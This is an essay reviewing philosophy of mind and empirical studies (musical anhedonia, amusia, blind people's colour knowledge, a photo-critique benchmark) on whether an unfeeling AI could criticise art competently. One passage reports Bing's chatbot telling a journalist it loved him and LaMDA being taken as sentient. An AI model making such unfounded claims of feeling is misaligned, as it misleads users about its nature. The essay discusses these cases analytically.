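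Identical reviews by a conscious critic and a zombie may also differ in truth. Chalmers distinguishes judgements about the world, such as "That's red!", from judgements about one's own experience, such as "I'm having a red sensation now." The zombie can be right about when the oboe enters, but it is wrong if it claims to have felt a pang of sadness, because it feels nothing.

"Consoling" is harder to classify. If it depends on listeners' feelings, as beauty does for Hume, a lone zombie could be right about what is consoling, because the people around it would have those feelings. If everyone were a zombie, any critic who called a work consoling would be mistaken. Jackson mentions a view compatible with this, on which two possible worlds must share all their aesthetic qualities if they are alike in every natural respect, including what their inhabitants experience. A zombie world would differ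 from ours in experience, so it could also differ in aesthetic qualities. A language model without experience would be like the lone zombie, because people respond to the works it discusses.

### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

The brain processes that make the zombie write "consoling" also occur in the conscious critic. Since we can explain the zombie's review without mentioning experience, we can explain hers in the same way, and her experience seems to have no part in the explanation.

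Chalmers accepts this for most behaviour. If a concert-goer sighs at an exquisite movement, he thinks we can explain the sigh by how the brain processes the sound and responds to it. He is more troubled that the same goes for what people say about consciousness itself, which he calls the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It arises from four claims:

1. Physical events have complete physical explanations.
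2. The physical facts settle what people judge about their own experiences, if a "judgement" is whatever state leads them to say and write such things.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone has experiences.
4. We know that we have experiences.

The first two claims imply that people's judgments that they are conscious have a complete physical explanation. Given the third, this explanation need not mention consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth. Astronomers know that there are stars, and the stars are part of the reason they think so. If consciousness is no part of the reason people think they are conscious, it is unclear how they could know that they are.

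Chalmers keeps all four claims and tries to show that the tension among them is tolerable. Others reject one of the claims. Some dualists, for example, reject the first because they think experience acts on the brain in ways that physics leaves out.

In 1982 Jackson held that felt qualities have no physical effects. He compared their apparent effects to what happens on screen in a Western. The image of Lee Marvin's fist moves and then seems to make the image of John Wayne's head move, but the projector and film produce both movements. Similarly, a listener may think that a pang of sadness made her write "moving", when one event in her brain caused both the pang and the word.

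If Chalmers or the early Jackson is right, the quality of a critic's reviews is no evidence that reviewing requires feeling, because the brain processes that accompany her feelings are enough to explain what she writes. The practical question is then whether a machine could have processes that do the same job. Chalmers allows that experience may contribute to what a belief means, so a zombie's judgement about a red sensation may have less content than his own. A zombie critic might likewise mean less by "consoling" than a conscious critic does, but no reader could tell from the reviews.

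### A musicologist who has never heard music

Jackson points out that his argument about Mary, the colour expert who has never seen colour, also works for hearing. In a musical version, Nora is a musicologist with normal hearing who has spent her life in a silent room. She knows all the physical facts about sound, ears and brains, has studied every score and review, and knows which bars make audiences laugh. She has written that Haydn builds his expositions from one theme more often than Mozart does, and that listeners find Haydn's quartets wittier. We can assume she is right on both points. She then leaves the room and hears a Haydn quartet.

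Most people think that Nora learns something, but philosophers disagree about what. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* puts the number of published papers on Mary at more than a thousand. None of the main answers implies that Nora's earlier claims about style were false.

Jackson's original answer was that Mary learns a new fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains the reasoning. If every fact were physical, Mary would have known everything about colour vision before she left her room. But she learns new truths about what seeing colours is like, so some facts are not physical. Jackson later gave up this conclusion and became a physicalist.

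Even if Nora does learn a new fact, her claim about how often Haydn used single themes is still true. Her claim about wit was also true, but she may not have fully understood it. Vaidya (2024) argues in *Can machines have emotions?* that Mary can understand colour words incompletely, much as someone who has studied geometry but no trigonometry incompletely understands triangles. Nora's understanding would be least complete for claims about how things sound. If she wrote that a cello sounds warmer than a violin, she would know that listeners agreed but not what the warmth was like.

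Jackson's early position was that felt qualities have no physical effects. Oddly, this implies that the quality Nora discovers cannot change a word of her next article. Her writing might improve after the concert, but only because listening had changed her brain.

David Lewis, building on work by Laurence Nemirow, argued that Mary gains abilities and does not learn any fact. His example in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) is Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lessons in chemistry or physiology can't teach you what it tastes like, and Lewis thinks this is because they can't give you the abilities you need. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists these as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

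Lewis imagines a device with two parts. One part stores information and answers questions. The other makes a template of each pattern the device encounters and uses it to recognise that pattern later. If the device has a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it still has no template, so it lacks the ability to recognise the pattern but does not lack information about it.

On this answer, Nora's generalisations left out no information, but she could not apply them by ear. She could identify a Haydn quartet from the score, but at first she could not identify it from a recording. She would also have to calculate things that other musicians can imagine, such as how a violin melody would sound on a clarinet. This hardly matters for someone who already knows every relevant fact, but it would matter much more for a real scholar, who has to notice things nobody has written down.

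An example in Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) suggests how much hearing can add to a description. A bird book describes the osprey's cry as a series of short, sharp whistles that sound annoyed. This rules out many birds but still fits a wide range of cries, and hearing the cry once narrows that range far more than words can. Dennett thinks this is because our hearing responds to a property of the sound that is too complex to put into words, and that no mysterious inner quality is needed. He compares this to an old spy trick of tearing a jelly box in two, so that each half identifies the other, because nobody could describe the torn edge well enough for a forger to reproduce it.

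A microphone and a trained network could also respond to a property that is too complex to describe. A text-only model is therefore rather like Lewis's data bank, while a model trained on recordings also has something like his templates. Lewis is strictly talking about recognising an *experience*, which a system without experience could not do. But to identify a quartet, a critic needs to recognise the sound, and Lewis's device could do that whether or not it felt anything.

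Lewis's answer remains controversial. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) presents the objection that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, but suggests that Lewis could reply. Paul Raymont objected that no set of abilities could amount to knowing what an experience is like, and *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis and Nemirow against him.

**Acquaintance.** Earl Conee proposed that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience of colour by having it, and gains no new fact or ability. This is somewhat like a person who has read every guidebook to Venice becoming acquainted with the city by going there. If Conee is right, Nora's articles might need no corrections or additions, because she had lacked only direct contact with the experiences she was writing about. Someone who accepts Wollheim's acquaintance principle could add that she had no right to call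 the quartets beautiful, but this doesn't follow from Conee's proposal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* also lists the reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can fly, but these are the same fact about the same man. Similarly, Nora may have already known what a quartet sounds like under a scientific description, and now know it under another. If so, her generalisations were already about the right things.

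Nora is still a much easier case than a system that feels nothing, because she already knows what it is to be consoled.

### Chase and Sanborn

These replies tend to separate how a thing sounds or tastes from how we react to it. Dennett questions this with a story about two Maxwell House coffee tasters, whose job is to keep the flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they joined about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Mr Chase says that it tastes the same as ever but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Mr Sanborn says that his standards have not changed but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes the same to him.

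Either man could be wrong. Chase's sense of taste may have drifted without his noticing, and Sanborn may be misremembering how good the coffee was. Tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes earlier, we should doubt his claim to remember a flavour from six years ago. If he does well on such tests and knows a great deal about coffee, his claim becomes more credible.

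Dennett thinks such tests can detect only large differences. Anything Chase says or does depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he judges that taste, so a small change in one could look just like a small change in the other. Brain scans would not show which had changed, because scientists would have to decide at which stage of the processing the taste occurs. Chase cannot tell by introspection, because he has only his present judgement and his memory to go on, and either may have changed.

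His wife thinks his story makes no sense: "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" Experienced beer drinkers sometimes say, similarly, that they did not come to like the taste of their first sip, because beer no longer tastes that way to them. Dennett concludes that people have no clear idea of a taste that stays the same when their reactions to it change.

Someone who loved Tchaikovsky's music at sixteen and finds it overblown at forty may be unable to say whether it sounds different to her now or her standards have changed. If that question has no answer, we cannot neatly divide a critic's response into a perception that a machine might share and a feeling that it must lack.

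Reactions such as surprise and impatience may be part of how Haydn's quartets sound to people, so a program that identifies Haydn but responds to nothing would lack more than pleasure. But a system with a full range of such reactions would be missing less than it seemed to be. It might linger over some passages, tire of others, and let both reactions affect what it looked for next.

Dennett's argument has a gap, because there could be a fact about whether the taste or the reaction changed even though nobody can find it out. Musical anhedonia also suggests that perceiving music and enjoying it are at least partly separable. Even so, he makes a good case against treating our own reports as the final authority on the matter.

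Practice can also change what seems indescribable. Dennett suggests plucking the lowest string of a guitar. Many people hear a single sound that they cannot analyse. If you pluck the string again while lightly touching it halfway along, you hear a purer note an octave higher. When you then pluck the open string again, you can hear that higher note inside the original sound. Part of what seemed ineffable was a detail that the listener had not yet learned to pick out, and software can pick out overtones too.

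### Functionalists and illusionists

Asking what an unfeeling system could say about art assumes that a system can be competent without having experiences. Functionalists deny this, at least if "competence" is defined broadly enough. They hold that a state is a pain or a pleasure because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Lewis, a functionalist of this kind, rejected the charge that such theories leave out how pain feels. He argued that since pain is a feeling, a theory of what pain is must also be a theory of how it feels.

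On this view, a system whose internal states did everything that hearing, surprise and delight do in a listener would hear the quartet and be delighted by it. Saying that it felt nothing would be a contradiction, like saying that a bachelor is married.

For a functionalist, whether a language model has feelings depends on how it produces its reviews, not only on how good they are. Vaidya discusses a machine imagined by Ned Block, which chats just as Block's Aunt Bertha would. Its programmers have stored a tree of sensible conversations, and it looks up a reply that fits the conversation so far. With a big enough tree, it could discuss Haydn as well as Aunt Bertha does. But nothing inside it would function as hearing or delight, so a functionalist could deny that it felt anything.

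Illusionists go further and say that experience does not have the special qualities it seems to have. Dennett, who is often counted among them, accepts that conscious experience is real but denies that it has properties that are private, impossible to describe, independent of everything else and directly known to the person who has them. He imagines a machine that analyses a wine sample and prints its chemical composition with a comment such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, yet most people feel that it must be missing something that no test could reveal. Dennett thinks that human tasters do not have this either.

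According to the website Reducing Suffering, "we are zombies" in the philosophers' sense of the word. If so, a machine cannot be a worse critic than we are for lacking conscious feeling, because we lack it too. A machine might still be worse because it hears less, remembers less or does not react as people do.

Illusionists have to explain why people are so sure that their experience has these qualities. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* offers a partial explanation. The part of the brain that produces reports presumably receives colours in a form that conveys each one at once, without further thought, rather than as lists of numbers. A zombie would therefore report an immediate, unanalysable sense of red, and it is hard to say how this report would differ from our own talk of the redness of red. The essay describes this result as confusing.

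Chalmers replies that these theories explain only what people do and say, and that experience itself still needs explaining. He thinks the disagreement comes from conflicting basic intuitions that argument cannot resolve, and estimates that almost a third of people side with the functionalists and illusionists.

Chalmers and his opponents disagree deeply about consciousness, but they both think that how a critic's brain works completely explains her words. Only people who think that experience changes behaviour in ways physics cannot explain have a direct argument that an unfeeling system would eventually say something wrong. For everyone else, the answer depends on whether machines can do the kind of processing that goes with feeling in people.

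### Emotions without feelings

Much talk about art is about emotion. According to a common argument, machines have no emotions because emotions require feelings and machines have no feelings. Vaidya calls this the naive argument and disputes that emotions require feelings, because he thinks some emotions, including anger, are essentially judgements.

Vaidya argues from the way people control their emotions. Suppose someone has wronged you, and you use meditation or breathing exercises to get rid of the hot feeling and the tension in your body. You may still judge that the person wronged you and act on that judgement later. He says you are still angry. If he is right, neither the feeling nor the tension is essential to anger.

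One objection is that calming down replaces one kind of anger with another. Vaidya answers that we would then have to count a new kind of anger whenever a person's heart rate fell slightly. Another objection is that anger without any feeling is absurd. He replies that his theory is meant to allow it.

Machines could then be angry if they could make the right judgements. Vaidya thinks making these judgements takes access consciousness, Block's term for having information available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A self-driving car, for example, can represent a pedestrian and brake, although it presumably has no subjective experience. Vaidya expects machines to have access consciousness once they have general intelligence, and concludes that they can have some emotions.

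Vaidya's claim that the calm person is still angry is weak. Many people would say that she has a grievance but is no longer angry, and his description of the case is not enough to show that they are wrong. His example also starts with anger that somebody felt, so it does not show that a being could be angry without ever having felt anything.

Vaidya accepts that some emotions are essentially felt, and lists rage, sympathy, empathy and compassion. A critic's indignation at a manipulative ending might survive without feeling, because it consists largely of the judgement that the director has cheated. Being moved by a slow piece of music seems closer to compassion, and it is hard to say what judgement would remain without the feeling. So even if Vaidya is right, his argument works best for emotions that consist largely of judgement, and gives little reason to think that an unfeeling system could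 appreciate music in the full sense.

### From fluent talk to feeling

If a model writes about a quartet with great sensitivity, people may conclude that it must have felt something. We make much the same inference about other people, and Jackson explains why it can be reasonable even if feelings have no physical effects. If you read in *The Times* that Spurs won a football match, you can be confident that *The Telegraph* reported it too, even though neither paper copied the other. You reason back from one report to the match, then forward to the other report. Similarly, when a friend says that a quartet moved her, you can reason back to what happened in her brain, then forward to what she felt.

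With people, the second step, from process to feeling, is fairly safe, because our brains are alike and we know from our own case what tends to accompany such processes. With a language model, the first step leads to a different process. The model learned from the writing of an enormous number of people to follow a description of a slow movement with words like "moving", and this may be enough to explain why it uses them. Similarly, a newspaper that compiles its match reports from other papers can be very reliable about the score, but its reports are no evidence that it sent anyone to the match.

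Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, argues that people may mistake a language model's claims to have feelings for signs of consciousness. A Google engineer concluded from conversations with LaMDA that it was sentient, and in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Šekrst treats such claims as hallucinations, meaning statements that go beyond anything the model's sources support. This classification assumes that the model has no feelings to report, so it cannot prove that the model has none. But even without that assumption, such claims tell us little, because training would probably lead a model to produce them whether or not it felt anything. Denials also tell us little, since developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings.

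One proposed remedy, which Šekrst traces to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness and see whether anything like consciousness still emerges. If such a model began to describe an inner life unprompted, it could not be repeating what people had said about theirs. Šekrst objects that developers would have to remove everything about perception, thought and understanding as well as the word "consciousness", which would leave little that we would call human knowledge.

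Removing descriptions of experience from a model's training data would remove nearly all art criticism, since nearly every review describes what someone saw, heard or felt. The model's reports of its own feelings, if it had any, would then be much more trustworthy, but it would have lost most of what it could have learned about how people discuss art.

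## People who describe music and colour without the usual experience

Many real people, unlike the imaginary Nora and zombie critic, lack an experience that most critics have. Some get no pleasure from music, some have trouble hearing pitch, and some have never seen colours. Researchers have tested what these people notice and understand, and the results are evidence of how well someone can describe a thing without the usual experience of it.

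### Musical anhedonia

About 5% of healthy adults have never got pleasure from music, according to Belfi (2017). Other people lose the pleasure after brain damage. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote in *Musicophilia* that this is common after strokes, and that such patients can find music emotionally flat while keeping all their musical perceptions and skills. These patients' cases suggest that people can keep their musical skill after losing the pleasure, but not that anyone could acquire the skill without it.

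People with lifelong musical anhedonia are therefore more informative. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, 2014) identified healthy people with the condition who were not depressed and who enjoyed other things normally. The study compared three groups of ten, according to *Some people are not moved by music*, an account by IDIBELL, one of the research institutes involved. The people with musical anhedonia gave low pleasure ratings to music that others enjoy. They also showed none of the usual involuntary bodily responses to it, so they were probably not just cautious about using the word "pleasure". They still perceived music normally and responded normally to winning money.

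The study is good evidence that people can perceive music without enjoying it. But a listener with normal perception may still be unable to tell which emotions a piece expresses, so this result alone does not show that the group could have described the music's mood.

*Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016) used brain imaging to compare three groups of 15 people who differed in how rewarding they found music. In the people with musical anhedonia, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, but gambling for money produced a normal amount. Their reward system seems to work, but music does not engage it in the usual way.

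The most extreme recorded case of musical anhedonia, a lack of pleasure in music, may be a man known as BW. Loui, Patterson and colleagues (2017) compared him, at age 53, with 46 other people in *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia*. BW enjoyed visual art but found his lack of response to music socially debilitating. He scored −9 on a questionnaire about the rewards of music, where the average is about 50. His score was 5.89 standard deviations below the comparison group's average. On another questionnaire, his answers indicated a lack of pleasure for 90.9% of the items about sounds but only 21.7% of the other items. The comparison group averaged 19.6% and 16.7%.

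BW scored 80.6% on a standard test of musical perception, and the comparison group averaged 81.4%. In this respect he seems a close human counterpart to a machine that processes music but feels nothing about it. The test does not show whether he could tell a graceful performance from a stiff one. Loui and colleagues were studying how the auditory and reward areas of his brain were connected, and they did not ask him to describe any music.

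Even people with musical anhedonia may enjoy some music. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music*, Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025) expected them to want to move to rhythmic music but to enjoy it less than other people. They played 51 short piano patterns to 17 people with musical anhedonia and 17 others of similar age, sex and musical experience. After each pattern, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much pleasure it gave them and how much it made them want to move.

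The groups did not differ significantly on either rating. Both rated moderately complex rhythms higher than very simple or very complex ones. In the people with musical anhedonia, the urge to move statistically accounted for all the effect of rhythm and harmony on pleasure. Romkey and colleagues suggest that wanting to move is itself a source of pleasure, one that can remain when others are missing.

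This result is uncertain because a study with 17 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference. Another study, which used drum breaks from real music, did find that people with musical anhedonia felt less pleasure, but they had a normal urge to move. Romkey and colleagues think that study's looser criteria may have included people who were depressed or had trouble perceiving music. Their own criteria were not very strict about musical pleasure, since they accepted anyone who scored in the lowest tenth on the questionnaire BW took. Some of these people probably enjoy music a little, and someone who enjoys a catchy rhythm has a starting point for understanding what others enjoy in an adagio.

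### Congenital amusia

Congenital amusia is a lifelong deficit in processing pitch that affects between 1.5% and 4% of people. Those affected often sing out of tune and cannot recognise a familiar melody without its words. Unlike people with musical anhedonia, they do not fully perceive music, though they may still enjoy it.

In *Influence of Background Musical Emotions on Attention in Congenital Amusia*, Fernandez, Vuilleumier and colleagues (2021) tested 15 people with amusia and 15 without. When one note in a short sequence changed by a quarter of a semitone, the people with amusia noticed the change about 33% of the time and the others 93%. Both groups then did a visual task while listening to classical pieces that expressed joy, tension, tenderness or sadness. After some of the pieces, they rated how strongly the music expressed each of the four emotions.

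The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 100, for the emotion each piece was meant to express. It also shows how many points higher that rating was than the average for the other three emotions, as a measure of how well people told the emotions apart.

| Emotion | Rating, amusia | Rating, others | Lead over other emotions, amusia | Lead over other emotions, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 70 | 84 | 46 | 62 |
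| Tension | 59 | 67 | 28 | 43 |
| Tenderness | 68 | 73 | 42 | 47 |
| Sadness | 48 | 56 | 12 | 19 |

People with amusia rated the emotions as less intense, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). They were also worse at telling the emotions apart, but not significantly (p = 0.08), so Fernandez and colleagues concluded that the two groups sorted the emotions about equally well. This conclusion seems too confident, because the people with amusia did worse on all four emotions, and with only 15 people in each group, a real difference could fail to reach significance.

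The participants rated what the music expressed, not what it made them feel, so the study does not show that people with amusia describe music well but feel it weakly. The only sign of how the music affected them came from the visual task, in which both groups responded an average of 15 milliseconds faster during joyful music than during sad music. If anything, this suggests that the music influenced people with amusia in the normal way.

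Other studies conflict with this one and with each other. Several found that people with amusia recognise emotions in music normally, apparently by relying on tempo, timbre and the roughness of clashing notes instead of fine differences in pitch. *Sensitivity to musical emotion is influenced by tonal structure in congenital amusia* (2017) notes that people with amusia can respond to dissonance because they hear its roughness. But Fernandez and colleagues discuss a 2018 study that found poorer recognition of emotions and normal ratings of intensity, nearly the reverse of their own result.

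The test method may explain some of this, since people with amusia tend to do worse when choosing one label from a list than when rating how strongly the music expresses an emotion. Researchers also disagree about whether amusia affects only music. Fernandez and colleagues treat it as a selective problem with pitch, but *Impaired socio-emotional processing in a developmental music disorder* (2016) reports that people with amusia also had difficulty with emotions they could see. When a person with amusia fails to hear that a melody is sad, the cause might therefore be a wider difficulty with emotions.

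Some people with amusia respond to features of music that they cannot report. In *Discrimination of tonal and atonal music in congenital amusia*, participants heard 12 pieces, each in a tonal version, organised around a home note, and an atonal version without one. People with amusia did worse than others on questions about the music's structure, but as well as others on questions about their own emotional response or how other people would perceive the piece.

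This gives some support to the view that critics need experience. A response to music can carry information that the listener cannot get by analysis, so a critic without such responses might miss something. Whether the response has to be conscious is less clear. The study's explanation is that people with amusia process musical structure but lack conscious access to it, which would mean that much of the useful processing happens without awareness.

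People with amusia can also like music. In *Individuals with congenital amusia remember music they like* (2023), Lévêque, Schellenberg and colleagues played 24 excerpts to 11 people with amusia and 11 without, and later tested whether the listeners recognised them. The people with amusia remembered the music less well overall, but liking an excerpt helped them remember it. Lévêque and colleagues conclude that people with amusia are sensitive to an aesthetic side of listening.

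### B.Z. and expressive playing

The strongest claim about aesthetic ability in amusia is based on a study of one person. *Preserved appreciation of aesthetic elements of speech and music prosody* (Loutrari and Lorch, 2017) compares B.Z., a 67-year-old Greek woman with a medical degree who could not remember tunes or dance to music, with 24 people who had no such difficulty.

In one task, B.Z. heard 32 pairs of recordings of the same melody and had to say whether the two were equally expressive. In some pairs, the recordings were identical. In others, one was mechanical and the other was expressive, with flexible timing, changes in loudness and smooth transitions between notes. She got 24 pairs right, and the comparison group averaged 24.16. In another task, she had to say whether each of 32 short tunes was happy or sad. She got 29 right, against an average of 30.37.

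B.Z. clearly did as well as other people, but the first task was not a demanding test of taste. Any audible difference between two recordings meant they were not equally expressive. A program that compared the sound files would get all 32 pairs right without identifying which version was the expressive one. Loutrari and Lorch credit a reviewer with a similar point, that B.Z. may have noticed small local differences, but they prefer the explanation that she heard each melody's expressiveness as a whole.

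The happy and sad tunes were also easy to tell apart without hearing pitch accurately, because the happy ones were louder and faster and lasted about half as long on average. B.Z.'s results show that someone with a severe pitch deficit can hear some of what makes a performance expressive. Loutrari and Lorch accept that the results do not show that she enjoyed what she heard, so "appreciation" in the paper's title means something closer to discernment.

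Surveys suggest that enjoyment of music varies a lot among people with amusia. Loutrari and Lorch describe a study of 17 people, many of whom engaged with music and appreciated it about as much as anyone else. Those with milder amusia did not appreciate it more. How accurately a person hears music therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much they enjoy it.

### Hearing sadness and liking the music

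Listeners without any disorder also separate the mood of a piece from their opinion of it. In *It's Sad but I Like It*, Brattico, Bogert and colleagues (2016) asked 13 musicians and 16 non-musicians to choose 16 pieces each: four happy and liked, four sad and liked, four happy and disliked, and four sad and disliked. Everyone managed this, though some needed help finding familiar music they disliked. People can evidently recognise happiness or sadness in music that gives them no pleasure.

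Participants rated excerpts on several scales, including whether the music was happy or sad, whether it *felt* happy or sad, and whether they liked it. They then listened to excerpts in a brain scanner. Music they liked produced more activity in the reward system and in areas involved in movement. Music they disliked produced more activity in the auditory cortex and the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Brattico and colleagues concluded that they had distinguished the brain areas for perceiving happiness and sadness in music from those for enjoying it.

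The separation is probably not complete. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found considerable overlap between the brain areas associated with musical pleasure and those associated with happy or sad music. Disliking a cheerful jingle is also a feeling, and often a strong one, so the experiment compared one feeling with another rather than with no feeling. It supports the modest conclusion that a listener does not have to enjoy a piece to describe its mood correctly. The study included nobody who had never felt sad, so it does not show whether such a person could learn to hear sadness in music.

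### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind know far more about colour than a story told by the philosopher John Locke suggests. In the story, a blind man thought hard about colours and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The man had missed something, and Locke meant this to show that nobody can learn what a colour is from words.

*Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people can say that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that people arrange colours in a circle. They must have learned this from conversation and reading, since they cannot perceive colour by touch or hearing. Models trained only on text have learned some of the same relations between colours.

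People born blind also understand why things have the colours they do. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that people born blind and sighted people reason about this similarly. Both groups think, for instance, that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Bananas have a typical colour because of the kind of thing they are, and stop signs need one so that drivers recognise them, but a car can be any colour its owner likes. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) similarly reports that blind and sighted people share more understanding of the colours of natural things, and of objects whose colour has a function, than of other objects.

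Someone who understands what colours are for can draw conclusions about objects that nobody has described to her, not just repeat facts. This ability supports the view that relations between terms can be enough for correct reasoning, at least when those relations include causes and purposes as well as similarities.

Blind people know the meanings of other visual words too. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) describes research by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults judged how similar such words were in meaning. Their judgements about words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" were almost indistinguishable. This is especially relevant to criticism, because a reviewer might say that a painted sea sparkles. But the participants only compared the meanings of words and did not judge whether a word suited a particular painting.

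Blind and sighted people differ in other respects. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), one study found that both groups considered elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people considered bears larger than cows. In another study, all but a few blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

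The second finding suggests that knowing a fact about colour is different from finding it important. Chlapanis and colleagues noticed something similar in language models, which rated how strongly words are connected with feelings fairly well but mentioned feelings less often than people did. In both cases, competence looks greater in answers to direct questions than in unprompted descriptions. A good critic has to notice the colours that matter in a painting without being asked.

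Language also seems to transmit some odd associations between colours and the other senses, though not at full strength. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but to a lesser extent. Critics often call colours heavy, warm or loud. A speaker who had never seen colours might apply these words to the right colours but underestimate how strong the associations are.

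Dream reports give some idea of how people talk when nobody is testing them. *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People* (2023) found that people born blind used colour words much less often than sighted people when describing their dreams (4.4% against 20.2%), and also made fewer visual aesthetic judgements (2.8% against 8.8%). The blind participants referred far more often to sounds, touch, tastes and smells. This is expected, because they were describing their own experiences. It does not show that they would be worse at discussing colours if the subject came up.

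This knowledge helps more with generalising than with judging new works. A woman born blind might correctly explain why Venetian painters' warm colours suited their subjects, but she could not say which of two unfamiliar paintings had the warmer palette until she learned what colours they contained. People born blind are therefore a closer comparison for a model trained only on text than for a multimodal model, which receives the picture as input. A closer comparison for a multimodal model is people with musical anhedonia, who hear music but do not enjoy it.

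### One missing experience and no experience

All these people are conscious and can draw on other experiences, which an unfeeling machine could not do. When a critic calls a quartet a delight, BW can think of the paintings he loves, and a blind woman who reads that a shade of red is loud has heard loud noises. Sauchelli could therefore accept most of this evidence and still insist on property-acquaintance.

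Even taken together, these cases do not show that a system without any subjective experience could discuss music and colour competently. Each person lacks one kind of experience but can draw on others, and such a system would have none to draw on.

The evidence does not show that these people's other experiences explain their competence either. Touch and hearing seem unlikely to help anyone learn that red is nearer to orange than to green. Language seems to be enough for facts like this, and the success of text-only models makes that more likely. But a person with musical anhedonia could understand words such as "consoling" from having been comforted by friends. Speakers probably rely on other experience more for some aesthetic terms than for others, and these studies were not designed to measure how much.

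These cases also don't settle whether relations are enough or the competence is borrowed. People born blind learned about colour from sighted people, and BW has spent his life among people who love music, so both views predict that they would know a good deal. The views differ on what would happen with something so new that there is no existing talk to learn from.

Loui and colleagues studied someone who almost entirely lacks musical pleasure, but did not test his descriptions of music. The studies of amusia did test people's judgements about expression and emotion, but many people with amusia enjoy music. Researchers could fill this gap by playing newly composed pieces to people with severe musical anhedonia and asking them which of two performances was more graceful, and why. Experienced listeners could then assess the answers without knowing who gave them.

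If people like BW did well, it would be strong evidence that a listener can apply aesthetic terms to new music without enjoying it. Poor results would be harder to interpret, because people who do not enjoy music have little reason to listen to it. BW scored 13 on the part of the questionnaire about seeking out music, while the comparison group averaged 53. Hume would expect anyone with so little practice to be a poor judge, whatever they felt. A machine need not lack practice, since its developers can train it on as much music as they like.

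## Tests of machine-written criticism

"Simplify the background so that the subject stands out" is reasonable advice for most amateur photographs, and a critic could give it without looking at any of them. A test of machine-written criticism therefore has to check whether a critique depends on the work, as well as whether it reads well.

### Critiques of amateur photographs

People post photographs on the Reddit forum r/photocritique and ask for advice. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies with critiques by nine multimodal models, which ranged from small models that anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The dataset contains 1,227 posts, each with a photograph, a title, usually a short description, and three critiques by people other than the photographer.

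The researchers wrote eight versions of the prompt. They varied the length of the critique, whether they requested one critique or three, whether they told the model to write as an experienced photographer, and whether they listed aspects such as lighting. In the main version, they told the model to write 50 to 150 words as an "experienced photographer" and listed no aspects. Two other versions differed from it only in requesting about as many words as people write. The researchers tested only seven of the models on all eight versions.

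Each model wrote three critiques per photograph. Good critics often say different things about the same photograph, so the researchers used software to compare each critique with all three human critiques and kept only the highest score. For example, a critique that scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would count as 0.7. If the best scores of the model's other two critiques were 0.6 and 0.5, its average for that photograph would be 0.6. As a baseline, the researchers scored each human critique against the other two in the same way.

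They used four measures of similarity. The table gives the results for the main prompt.

| Measure | What it compares | Nine models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The general topic of each critique, summarised as a list of numbers | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | Overall meaning, as judged by a model trained to assess translations | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |
| ROUGE-L | Words that appear in the same order | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
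| BERTScore | Individual words, matched by their meaning in context | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |

On the first two measures, every model resembled the human critics more than the critics resembled one another, but none did on the other two.

Length explains part of this disagreement. The models averaged between 101 and 151 words, and people averaged 54. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to write only 20 to 45 words about the same photographs, its BERTScore rose from 0.103 to 0.175, well above the human baseline. But its embedding similarity fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.618, so length does not explain why the models do so well on that measure.

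### The wrong photograph, or none

For 500 of the posts, the researchers kept the title and description but gave the models a different photograph or no photograph. They then compared the new critiques with what people had written about the original photograph. These are the embedding similarities for four of the models.

| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
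| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 |

Across all the models and prompts in this test, scores averaged 0.104 higher with the right photograph than with the wrong one, but only about 0.03 higher than with none. GPT-5.5 scored 0.579 without a photograph, above the human baseline of 0.514. The comparison slightly favours the model, because each of its critiques had three human critiques to match and each human critique had only two. Even so, the score is a poor measure of criticism, because a model can beat people without seeing the photograph.

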